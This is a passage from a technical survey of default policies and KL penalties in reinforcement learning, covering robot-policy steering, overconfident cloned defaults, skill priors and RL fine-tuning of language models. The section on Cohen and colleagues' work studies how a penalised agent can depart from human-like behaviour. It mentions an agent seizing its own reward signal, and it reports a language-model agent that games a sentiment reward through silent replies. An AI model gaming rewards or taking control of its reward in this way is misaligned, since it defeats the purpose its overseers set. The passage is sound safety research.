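3. A second network learns to predict the value of each choice of noise. For training, the method draws random noise, computes the action that it would produce, and looks up that action's value in the first network.
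4. The agent's noise policy changes to favour noise with a high predicted value.

The second network is useful because many noise vectors lead to nearly the same action. After trying one, the agent can estimate the value of the others without moving the robot. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, this version needed about half as much experience as one that learned the value of noise directly.

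The real-robot experiments used the simpler, direct version. In the first, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes with DSRL. A standard method combined the same demonstrations with the robot's own experience but did not build on the pretrained policy. It succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts, with or without a person stepping in to correct the robot during training.

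They also steered π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters (unrelated to the default policy π0). Its success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20 after 80 practice episodes. Its success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20 after 65 episodes. There were few trials, but the gains on the cube and toaster tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

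A model of this size adds a difficulty because its noise has so many numbers. In simulation, it plans 50 actions at once with 32 numbers each, so the agent would have to choose 1,600 numbers. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead had the agent choose 32 numbers and repeated them for all 50 actions. On a simulated task that was not part of the model's training, putting cream cheese in a tray, success rose from about 20% to almost 100% within about 10,000 steps. Repeated noise covers only a small part of the model's range, so that part must have contained a good solution.

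### What steering cannot reach

Unlike PARROT's network, a diffusion model is not guaranteed to be invertible, so some actions may have no noise that produces them. DSRL also keeps each noise value within a fixed range, often between −1.5 and 1.5, because the pretrained policy becomes unreliable with noise that was rare in its training. The agent is therefore restricted in a way closer to OPAL's, and it cannot take actions that the allowed noise does not produce, however much reward they would earn.

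Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options to choose from, and that they cannot tell in advance how much a given policy can improve. Demonstration quality was less of a problem. In a simulated task, DSRL learned somewhat more slowly from the demonstrations of inexperienced operators but soon reached the same success rate. The resulting policy took slightly longer to complete the task.

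A pretrained policy that always fails at a task can still be capable of the movements the task requires. In offline tests on the OGBench benchmark, steering raised a cloned policy's score from 0 to 88 on a task with several household objects. Steering did less well in mazes, scoring 40 in a large ant maze, where the best alternative scored 91, and 0 in a giant one, where the best alternative scored 27.

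*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) criticises DSRL for needing extra networks and careful tuning, and for failing on larger models unless it repeats the noise. The paper proposes a simpler way to steer, which is to search for a single good noise vector and use it in every state.

Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, moved the point of control. Their method, ZPRL, trains a short vector z that summarises what the robot's cameras and joints report, and the pretrained policy acts on this summary. Reinforcement learning then adds a small adjustment:

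new z = z + λ × adjustment

The constant λ sets how far the agent can move from the original policy's behaviour. On the nut-and-peg task, where the pretrained policy succeeded about 40% of the time, final success was 86% with λ = 0.1, 98% with λ = 0.2 and 74% with λ = 0.5. Small adjustments gave the agent too little control, while large ones probably produced summaries unlike any the pretrained policy had learned to handle.

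On four tasks with real robots, ZPRL raised the success rate by an average of 33.7 percentage points, with one training run per task. The hardest task was using two arms to put banknotes into a wallet, where the success rate rose from 20% to 77.5% after 949 episodes, or about 12.5 hours. Yu and colleagues say the method cannot create movements the pretrained policy lacks. If the robot had to flatten bent banknotes first, for instance, it would need new demonstrations.

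### Combining a learned action space with a penalty

Sun and Song (*From Prior to Pro*, 2026) argue that the pretrained policy's failures limit what steering can achieve. Their method, DICE-RL, lets the agent take actions outside that policy's range, but penalizes it for doing so. The pretrained policy proposes an action, and a second network adds a correction to it, as in ReSkill.

Training rewards corrections that raise the estimated value Q and penalises them in proportion to their squared size. This penalty resembles the KL penalty used with default policies, because the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres.

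DICE-RL removes the penalty for a correction when the corrected action's estimated value is at least as high as the proposed action's, but slightly below the return the agent has actually recorded from that state. The second condition guards against inflated estimates, which could otherwise lead the agent away from sensible behaviour.

Sun and Song tested DICE-RL on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. A policy pretrained on 50 demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time, and DICE-RL raised this to more than 90% within about 2,000 episodes. It also learned from less experience than DSRL, even when DSRL trained on the same mixture of demonstrations and new experience.

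The two studies differ on how long to train the original policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that tripling the training time had almost no effect on how well DSRL could steer it. Sun and Song got their best results from policies at an intermediate stage of training. Policies trained for longer had a narrower range of actions and proposed good ones less often, so reinforcement learning had fewer good actions to learn from.

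## What the agent falls back on in unfamiliar states

A default policy learned from recordings is supported by data only in states that resemble the recorded ones. In a state with no recordings, a cloned policy built from counts chooses actions uniformly at random, but a neural network has no such rule. It produces a distribution over actions for any input, and far from the recordings that distribution depends on how the network extrapolates. The KL penalty still pulls the agent towards that distribution.

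Agents often reach unfamiliar states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that behaviour cloning trains a policy on the states in the demonstrations but not on those that its own errors lead to. For example, a slightly misaligned grasp can put a robot arm in a position that appears in no demonstration. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which a simple cloned policy makes exponentially larger errors when it acts than it did in training, even though the system it controls is stable. In the worst case that *World Action Planner* (2026) analyses, the expert's action in one state gives no information about its action in another, so an imitator can only guess in states the expert never visited. Most real tasks are more regular, and a policy can extrapolate successfully, but its fit to the demonstrations does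 not show whether it has done so.

### When the default is too confident

Many cloned policies output a Gaussian over actions, with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0. Ideally σ0 would grow in unfamiliar states, but it can shrink instead. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues cloned demonstrations of a simulated five-fingered hand opening a door. The policy's variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

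This can happen because of the training loss, which is low when the network gives the recorded actions a high probability. That favours a small σ0 wherever the demonstrator behaved consistently. The loss does not depend on σ0 in states outside the data, so σ0 can be just as small there, or smaller.

For one action dimension, the divergence between the agent's Gaussian and the default's is

KL(π ‖ π0) = ln(σ0/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ0)²] / (2σ0²) − 1/2

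The default's variance is in the denominator, so a small σ0 magnifies any gap between the two means. It magnifies the gradient even more sharply relative to the gap, because the default pulls an action a towards its mean with strength α|a − μ0| / σ0². The table shows both quantities for an agent with σ = 0.1 whose mean is 0.5 away from the default's.

| Default's σ0 | KL divergence | Pull at the agent's mean, for α = 1 |
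|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

In training, this pull competes with the slope of Q. At 5,000, the reward has little effect, and the agent moves towards a mean that may be a poor extrapolation.

To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues took a default policy whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return and gave it the same variance in every state, trying 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients became extremely large, and the agent's returns dropped or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

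A minimum variance would keep the numbers finite but would not make the default less confident away from the data. The cloned defaults in the main experiments already had a floor of about 0.01. Adding an entropy bonus to the cloning loss did not prevent the collapse, and combining several networks did not fully prevent it.

The remedy was to replace the network with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the action in a new state from the demonstrated actions in similar states. Its variance starts at a preset value and shrinks only near the data. With a single demonstrated state, no noise and a common measure of similarity, the variance as a fraction of the preset value is

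1 − exp(−d²)

where d is the distance from that state, in units that the designer chooses. The fraction is 0 at the demonstrated state, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The penalty therefore holds the agent close to the expert near the demonstrations and loosens further away, where the agent has to explore.

With this default and 25 demonstrations, the simulated hand opened the door in 90% of attempts after 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many interactions. Another test kept the Gaussian process's mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time by itself, and changed only how the default computed its variance. After training, the hand succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variance and at most 20% of the time with variances from neural networks. This is good evidence that misplaced confidence caused the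 failures, since all the defaults recommended the same average actions.

The remedy lengthened a round of training from 12 seconds to 47 in a simulated running task with 15,000 recorded steps. The time needed to evaluate the default grows with the square of the number of recorded steps, which is a serious obstacle for a dataset like PARROT's, with 1.25 million image-action pairs. On the running task, however, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as all 15 demonstrations.

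Wagenmaker and colleagues apply a similar principle to cloning itself. Their method, posterior behavioural cloning, averages over the demonstrator policies that could have produced the recordings. Suppose an arm can lift, tilt or sweep, and every mixture of the three was equally plausible beforehand. The average is then

π(a | s) = [T(s, a) + 1] / [T(s) + 3]

After two recordings that both show a lift, a policy trained by ordinary cloning always lifts. The averaged policy lifts with probability 0.6, and tilts or sweeps with probability 0.2 each. After 200 recorded lifts, it lifts 99% of the time. A version built on diffusion models made later reinforcement learning more effective, in simulation and on real robots, without lowering the policy's performance before that training.

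### Choosing a default to suit the state

A wide default avoids steering the agent towards bad behaviour because it barely favours any behaviour over another. Another option is to keep a second default for the states that the first does not cover. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (Pertsch, Lee and colleagues, 2021) does this with SkiLD, a successor to SPiRL.

SkiLD learns a general skill prior, p, from a large set of recordings of many tasks. It also learns a specialised distribution over skills, q, from a few demonstrations of the new task. A classifier, D(s), estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations, and this estimate divides the penalty between the two:

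penalty = D(s) α_q KL(π ‖ q) + [1 − D(s)] α KL(π ‖ p)

Where D(s) is 0.9, the agent is penalized mainly for departing from the demonstrated skills, and where it is 0.1, mainly for departing from the general prior. The agent also receives a bonus proportional to ln D(s) − ln[1 − D(s)], which is 2.20 in the first case and −2.20 in the second, before weighting. This bonus encourages the agent to return to states where the demonstrations apply.

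The tests were a maze with 5 demonstrations, the simulated kitchen with 20, and an office-cleaning task for a robot arm with 50. SkiLD learned faster than the alternatives on all three, including SPiRL and several methods that used the demonstrations without a general skill prior. In the kitchen, an agent with q as its only default failed because it followed q into states where q was wrong. An agent with only p and the bonus also failed, because it had too many skills to explore. Removing the bonus only slowed learning.

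How much the demonstrations helped depended on how well the general recordings matched the new kitchen task. SPiRL learned about as efficiently as SkiLD when the match was good, but struggled when it was poor because it could not both earn the reward and stay close to its prior.

SkiLD's classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the general recordings, so in a state unlike either, its output D(s) is also an extrapolation.

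*ASPiRe* (Xu, Veloso and Song, 2022) bases the choice on estimated value instead of resemblance to the data. It starts with several skill priors, each learned from expert recordings of one kind of behaviour, such as navigating, pushing a box or avoiding an obstacle. A network assigns each prior a weight wᵢ(s), and the weights in any state add up to 1. The penalty is the weighted sum of the divergences from the priors.

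This sum pulls the agent towards a combined prior, which is proportional to the product of the separate priors, each raised to the power of its weight. The product favours actions that are reasonably likely under both priors. Suppose a navigation prior gives going forward a probability of 0.70, swerving 0.29 and stopping 0.01, while an avoidance prior gives them 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. With a weight of one half each, the combined prior gives swerving a probability of 0.71, whereas a plain average would give it 0.39.

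To learn the weights, ASPiRe samples 20 skills from the combined prior, averages their estimated Q, and adjusts the weights to raise this average. Early in training, an extra term keeps the weights nearly equal because the Q estimates are still unreliable.

Xu and colleagues compared ASPiRe with SPiRL trained on all the recordings together. ASPiRe learned faster and succeeded more often in a maze with obstacles and on two tasks with a simulated ant. They suggest that SPiRL's prior had learned an average of the different behaviours, which gave little guidance where the agent needed a particular one. In the maze, ASPiRe used only the navigation prior until an obstacle came into view, and then combined it with the avoidance prior. In an ant task that required no pushing, it gave the pushing prior a low weight.

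ASPiRe needs someone to sort the recordings by behaviour beforehand and has no direct test for unfamiliar states. Because the weights add up to 1, the penalty applies in full even in states where none of the priors has any data. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez allow for that case in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing Policy Regularization*, which uses a statistical test in each state to decide whether to transfer an earlier policy or rely on what the agent is learning now.

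### Closeness to an imitator and closeness to a person

Uncertainty in the default policy helps an agent that needs to explore, but it is a weakness if the default is meant to prevent harmful behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to a very good imitator of a trusted person and still do things that person would never do.

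Part of the problem is the KL divergence itself. Let τ be the person's policy, π0 the imitator's and π the agent's. Training the imitator makes KL(τ ‖ π0) small, and the penalty makes KL(π ‖ π0) small, but neither limits KL(π ‖ τ). Suppose the person never sweeps, the imitator sweeps 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(τ ‖ π0) is 0.01 and KL(π ‖ π0) is 0, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite.

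The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives shorter programs more weight. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard for prediction that no computer can run exactly. The theorem takes any measure of utility U and any event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy achieves nearly the highest utility that the model predicts is possible, while its total divergence from the imitator, in bits, stays below about

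d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × p)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and d is a small constant. The last term involves the product of the target utility v and the probability p that the model gave to the history so far. A designer can often choose v so that this product is simple.

The proof alters each hypothesis about the person so that it makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts a switch to the high-utility policy. If describing the alteration takes 20 extra bits, the altered version starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Recordings made before E can't reduce that share, because both versions predict the same actions until then. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of about one in a million. An agent that makes the switch incurs a total penalty of at most 20 bits (13.9 nats, the unit used elsewhere)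 for everything it does afterwards. The imitator soon assigns a high probability to the agent's new behaviour.

More data helps very little, because an event can be easy to describe and still be new to the imitator. The first day of 2030 will be such an event, however many years of earlier recordings the imitator has. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

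The result is a safety problem only if the agent can find a policy with near-maximal reward and that policy would be harmful, for instance because the agent could get the reward by taking control of its own reward signal. The theorem also leaves open the possibility that a very small limit on total divergence would keep the agent safe. A penalty on divergence gives less protection than a limit, because extra reward collected for long enough will outweigh a one-off penalty.

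The agent still cannot take actions that have zero probability under the default policy, but this gives little protection here because an ideal Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to almost every action.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent received more reward when a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. The unmodified model was also the default, and the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 for divergence from it over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

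With a budget of 20, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the model itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10, it could only partly establish the same pattern. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original model's teacher better than the trained one 89% of the time for the larger budget and 85% for the smaller.

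An agent that always does something the default does once in about 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 from the default. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data would contain such a persistently silent teacher. If they are right, the agent was further from the people the model imitates than from the model. The agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations, which suggests that the total divergence budget matters more than the average per token.

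The experiment shows that an agent can depart from human-like behaviour with little penalty by following a simple pattern. It does not show that the best policies are usually simple, which the theorem also relies on, and it was run without waiting for an unprecedented event. The evidence comes from six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that earned little reward after training.

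### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one hypothesis assigns lifting, tilting and sweeping probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another assigns them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The imitator gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do.

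If the set contains the true description of the person, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The exact method is impossible to compute, and the researchers had no practical approximation to test. Several neural networks could stand in for the set of hypotheses, though the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method also requires people to be available to answer requests for help. These requests become rare over time, in that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum, but this doesn't set a time by which they stop.

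Commenters on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questioned how useful such an agent would be. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do what they could not do themselves. A person can recognise a cure for malaria as good without being able to carry out the steps to it, so judgements of reward may generalise further than examples of behaviour. Another replied that reward also becomes unreliable in new situations, and that imitation is not obviously the more limited of the two. A commenter also suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the conversation have to look normal. A silent teacher might fail that test, but the commenter had not tried it.

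*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic instead of relying on a KL penalty to keep the policy cautious. Language models trained with an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it, but those trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without it. This approach depends on the reward model being pessimistic wherever it might be wrong, which is hard to guarantee in unfamiliar situations.

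The field is now more varied than the 2024 paper's description of all leading language models as agents with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. In *Lecture 10* of a course on language-model training, Lambert presents the penalty as part of learning from human preferences, but notes that best practice is different when a program can check the answers.

### When the environment changes

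A default can also go wrong in a familiar task if the world has changed since the data was recorded. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with agents that use websites. The agents learned reusable skills on one version of a site and then attempted the same kinds of task after the site had changed. The benchmark has 355 tasks on three systems, for managing software projects, online shops and web content.

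The researchers changed the sites by installing a newer version or another visual theme, altering the page's appearance and underlying code, or adding a pop-up that blocked every click until the agent closed it. The goals, the relevant data and the scoring stayed the same, and every task remained solvable. The table averages results across four ways of learning skills. Its first row combines the original sites with the newer versions and themes.

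| Condition | Success | Average steps | Skill calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 41.0% | 8.5 | 9.8% |
| Altered appearance and code | 35.2% | 9.4 | 16.7% |
| Blocking pop-up | 18.7% | 12.0 | 27.6% |

Chen and colleagues also examined how one agent behaved on shop tasks that it had solved before the site changed but failed afterwards. The agent used the language model GPT-5 mini and ASI, a method that stores skills as short programs. To find the total of the last five completed orders, it had opened and read the order list on the original site, but on the new version it skipped the list and immediately reported an out-of-date figure.

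After the changes to appearance and code, the agent kept trying to select an option from what had been a filter menu but was now a table heading. It repeated the failing action until it ran out of steps, as it did in 9 of the 10 failures of this kind. When the pop-up covered a link, the agent repeatedly clicked the link. It stopped to ask whether it could proceed, which suggests that it had detected a problem, but it never closed the pop-up. It ran out of steps in 26 of the 29 pop-up failures.

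These cases resemble an agent falling back on a default that no longer fits, but the skills can explain only part of the decline. On the new versions, adding the pop-up reduced ASI's success from 42% to 16%, although the agent called a stored skill only about once in 20 tasks. Most of that drop probably came from how the language models handled a blocked page. The three models in the main comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often. The agents had no KL penalty holding them to their skills, so the benchmark does not measure how strongly a default would persist under such a penalty.

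The researchers' method, MPCR, improved the results without changing the skills. At each step, it takes up to two possible actions, checks whether the current page allows them, and has the language model rank them. Its design follows the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, using the learned skills as the default and recent experience to estimate Q. Average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, came on the original sites with the pop-up. When the site had also changed version or theme, success rose only from 17.8% to 20.0%.

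## Does the default outlast learning or only speed it up?

A trained agent's behaviour can resemble its default policy for three reasons. The default affects which actions the agent tries during training. It also changes which policy scores best, as long as the penalty weight α is above zero. And when several solutions earn the same reward, the default influences which one the agent learns.

Policies can stick to a default for different reasons and still behave the same way. Suppose three robot arms all usually lift the kettle after training. The first never tried sweeping, so it can't reliably estimate the reward for it. The second has learned that sweeping earns slightly more reward than lifting, but not enough to offset the penalty. The third gets the same reward for both and lifts because it tended to lift from the start. If sweeping does earn more reward, a few demonstrations could change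 what the first arm does. Removing the penalty would change what the second does. Neither would make sweeping better than lifting for the third.

### When the default leaves no trace

A default that only guides the search can lose its influence completely. If an agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, its estimate of Q for each action approaches the true value, however rarely the default chose that action. If α also falls to zero, the best policy depends only on Q, so two agents that began with opposite defaults end up taking the same action wherever a single action has the highest Q.

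Real training meets neither condition. Attempts take time and money, so an agent may never try a rare action. If the default sweeps 1% of the time when the kettle is full, an arm that follows it has about a 13% chance of never sweeping in 200 tries. The problem can grow as training continues, because an agent that increasingly favours what has worked tries alternatives less often.

Methods that penalise divergence from the default also tend to keep the penalty throughout training. SPiRL adjusts the penalty's weight, α, to hold the divergence near a target rather than to phase the penalty out. Some language-model training omits the penalty, but omitting it does not address limited exploration. Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that such training rarely runs to convergence, so the model typically stays close to its starting point even without a penalty.

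When actions are equally good, however, the learned policy keeps the default's proportions among them even as α approaches zero. More exploration cannot change those proportions, because there is no better action to find.

### How much of the benefit comes from exploration

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much exploration contributes to the performance of hierarchical agents, in which a high-level policy directs a low-level one. In its four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, with or without a maze. The best hierarchical agent was HIRO. Its high-level policy chose a new goal position every ten steps, and its low-level policy learned to reach it. HIRO performed well, while agents without a hierarchy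 made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

A hierarchy might help by producing better experience or by making the same experience easier to learn from. To separate the two, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, with a single policy that chose motor commands directly. It drew 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own. With suitable settings, it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor task.

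The shadow agent worked best with multi-step rewards. To estimate the value of an action, it added up the rewards it received over three steps, then added its own estimate of what would follow. This made rewards affect earlier decisions sooner. However, an agent that used multi-step rewards without HIRO's data still made almost no progress.

The researchers then replaced HIRO's exploration with two simpler, non-hierarchical methods. *Explore & Exploit* trains one policy to earn the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen positions. It repeatedly picks one of them to control the robot for several steps, choosing the exploring policy 20% of the time. *Switching Ensemble* trains five policies on the task reward and randomly switches which one controls the robot. In both methods, every policy chooses motor commands directly, and no high-level policy learns when to use each one.

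These substitutes recovered almost all of the hierarchy's advantage. Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchical agents on every task except pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble matched them on every task except moving the obstacle. Both usually performed better when a policy kept control for several steps at a time. They also needed a separate network for each policy, so the gain did not come from exploration alone.

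This supports the view that skills mainly speed up the search, but the link to behaviour priors is indirect because HIRO learned its low-level policy during the task and used no recordings. Nachum and colleagues also did not test whether a hierarchy helps on later tasks, which is the main purpose of methods such as SPiRL.

Offline learning provides evidence that skills don't help only by improving exploration. OPAL's agent learned from fixed recordings without trying any actions itself, yet skills raised its success in the large ant maze from about 15% to 70%. Ajay and colleagues, including Nachum, contrast this with the 2019 finding. They suggest that skills help because a reward has to influence fewer earlier decisions, and that skills may also be better options to choose from than single actions. The number of decisions probably matters more, since the gain disappeared when each skill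 lasted only one step.

That explanation resembles the only training benefit that Nachum and colleagues found, and multi-step rewards could provide that benefit without a hierarchy. OPAL's main comparison did not include CQL with multi-step rewards, so it does not show how much of the gain requires skills.

OPAL's decoder permanently limits what the agent can do, but it does not make the agent keep preferring the recorded behaviour when alternatives are available.

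### Robots that lose what they copied

If copied behaviour lasted by itself, an agent that starts from a good cloned policy would not need a penalty to keep it. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues tested this in *XQCfD* (2026) on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse reward, such as opening a door, lifting a block and stacking three cubes. The agent cloned expert demonstrations, usually 200 per task, and then learned by trial and error with a constant KL penalty for departing from the cloned policy. They designed its network to spread probability widely over actions in unfamiliar states, which reduces the overconfidence that Rudner and colleagues had found in cloned defaults.

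Without the KL penalty, the agent completely lost the cloned behaviour in 6 of the 11 tasks and failed to learn the task afterwards. In the other 5, the cloned policy started with a low success rate, and the agent did not need the penalty. Each condition used ten random seeds, so unlucky runs probably don't explain the result.

Palenicek and colleagues attribute this kind of unlearning to poor early estimates of Q. Under any estimates, the best penalised policy has an expected Q at least as high as the default's. But if the estimates are wrong, a policy with a higher estimated Q can perform much worse than the default. A value network with random initial weights has no tendency to favour the demonstrator's actions, and training moves the policy towards whichever actions have high estimates.

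Suppose lifting is the right action, but the arm's estimates wrongly give sweeping an advantage of 1. With α = 1 and a default that lifts 90% of the time, the arm still lifts 77% of the time. With a uniform default, it lifts only 27% of the time. It then succeeds less often, so it gets fewer rewards from which to correct its estimates.

This account is incomplete, because XQCfD trains its value network on the demonstrations before any trial and error, yet the agent still lost its behaviour without the penalty. Palenicek and colleagues also find it unclear why the agent could not recover with more experience, even though some agents that learned from scratch eventually succeeded.

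The comparison has the same weakness as SPiRL's ablation. It replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the result shows that cloned behaviour faded when the policy was rewarded for acting more randomly, but not that it would fade with neither term.

In a separate test, a weaker penalty (lower α) caused a larger drop in performance when trial and error began, but allowed more improvement later. A strong penalty held back agents whose cloned policy was weak, so the penalty preserves bad defaults as well as good ones.

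Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, reached the opposite conclusion about the penalty. They fine-tuned a pretrained diffusion policy that plans paths for a wheeled robot, with the penalty weight set to zero. The success rate in simulated homes that the robot had not visited during fine-tuning rose from 52.0% to 58.7%. They state that removing the penalty improved performance, probably because the policy could then adapt to obstacle arrangements that were rare in its original data. Their ablation results give no figures comparing performance with and without the penalty, so this is weaker evidence than the XQCfD experiment.

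Several differences could explain why the two findings differ. The navigation method used no learned value network, so an untrained network's poor estimates could not harm the policy. For each decision, it sampled 16 paths, scored them with a fixed formula that rewarded progress and penalised collisions, and favoured those scoring above the group's average.

Other parts of the method also kept the policy close to its starting point. Sheng and colleagues froze about 93% of the network's parameters and used *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a path's probability by more than a set factor in one update. Without clipping, the success rate was 55.3%. When they trained the whole network, the success rate averaged 52.0%, no better than before fine-tuning, and varied much more between runs.

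The starting policy also failed almost half the time, so it had less good behaviour to lose than the strong cloned policies in XQCfD. A penalty may therefore matter most when the default is good, the estimates of Q are unreliable and nothing else keeps the agent close to the default. To check this, one could freeze most of XQCfD's policy network after cloning and see whether the agent still loses the cloned behaviour without a penalty.

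### The pretrained language model as a default

A pretrained language model is the largest kind of default policy in use. Its actions are tokens, its offline data is a large body of text, and reinforcement learning starts from its learned probabilities. If this default only speeds up learning, further training should eventually produce solutions that the base model could not.

Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

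1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves a problem, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can solve it at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them when both were given more attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per question. In another experiment, training raised the share of training questions solved in one attempt (pass@1)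 from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the hardest questions it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

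The researchers used no KL penalty when they compared six training algorithms, so a penalty did not cause these limits there. When they added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising, since keeping a model close to the more varied base model should preserve variety. But a weight this small barely restrains a model when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the test provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

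Yue and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to copy solutions from a stronger one, and it did better than its base model at every k. This suggests that the limit came from the solutions models found during reinforcement learning, not from the size of the network. Wu and colleagues' tally of questions gained and lost also suggests this.

### Why a model stays close without a penalty

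Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason why reinforcement learning can preserve a default even when α is zero. Suppose an arm's starting policy lifts with probability 0.6, sweeps with probability 0.3 and slides the kettle with probability 0.1. Sweeping and sliding both succeed, and lifting fails. If the arm samples from this policy and learns only from its successes, it moves towards sweeping with probability 0.75 and sliding with probability 0.25, which keeps their original 3:1 ratio.

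This new policy has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting one. A policy that always slides succeeds just as often, but its divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the successes produces the closest distribution among those that succeed every time. They extended the result to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, showing that under certain conditions repeated training converges to the fully successful policy closest to its starting point.

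One of those conditions is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. A neural network may not satisfy this, so much of the support comes from experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left the models' earlier abilities nearly unchanged, whereas supervised training reached similar performance on the new tasks but caused a much greater loss of earlier abilities.

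To study training that had fully converged, the researchers used a small network that classified images of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even one, so there were many equally good solutions. They measured how much the network had forgotten of an earlier task, classifying pictures of clothing. Its divergence from the starting network on the digit task predicted forgetting, whichever training method they used. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language-model experiments.

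Forgetting seems to depend on how close the trained network stays to the starting one, and reinforcement learning is only one way to keep it close. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose correct labels as close as possible to the starting network's own answers. On the science questions, models trained on their own outputs stayed closer to the base model than models trained on fixed examples. Also learning from wrong answers made little difference.

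A default can therefore outlast training without any penalty, provided several solutions earn the reward. This persistence is weaker than resistance to reward, because if sweeping were the only action that succeeded, the successful policy closest to the default would always sweep, however likely the arm had been to lift before training.

The choice among equally rewarded solutions can matter when the task later changes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a small language model to find paths through graphs that had both short, easy routes and longer ones, and rewarded all valid routes equally. In one method, *self-distillation*, the model learned from a copy of itself that received a correct answer as a hint. The copy favoured answers that resembled the hint, and the hints were usually common answers.

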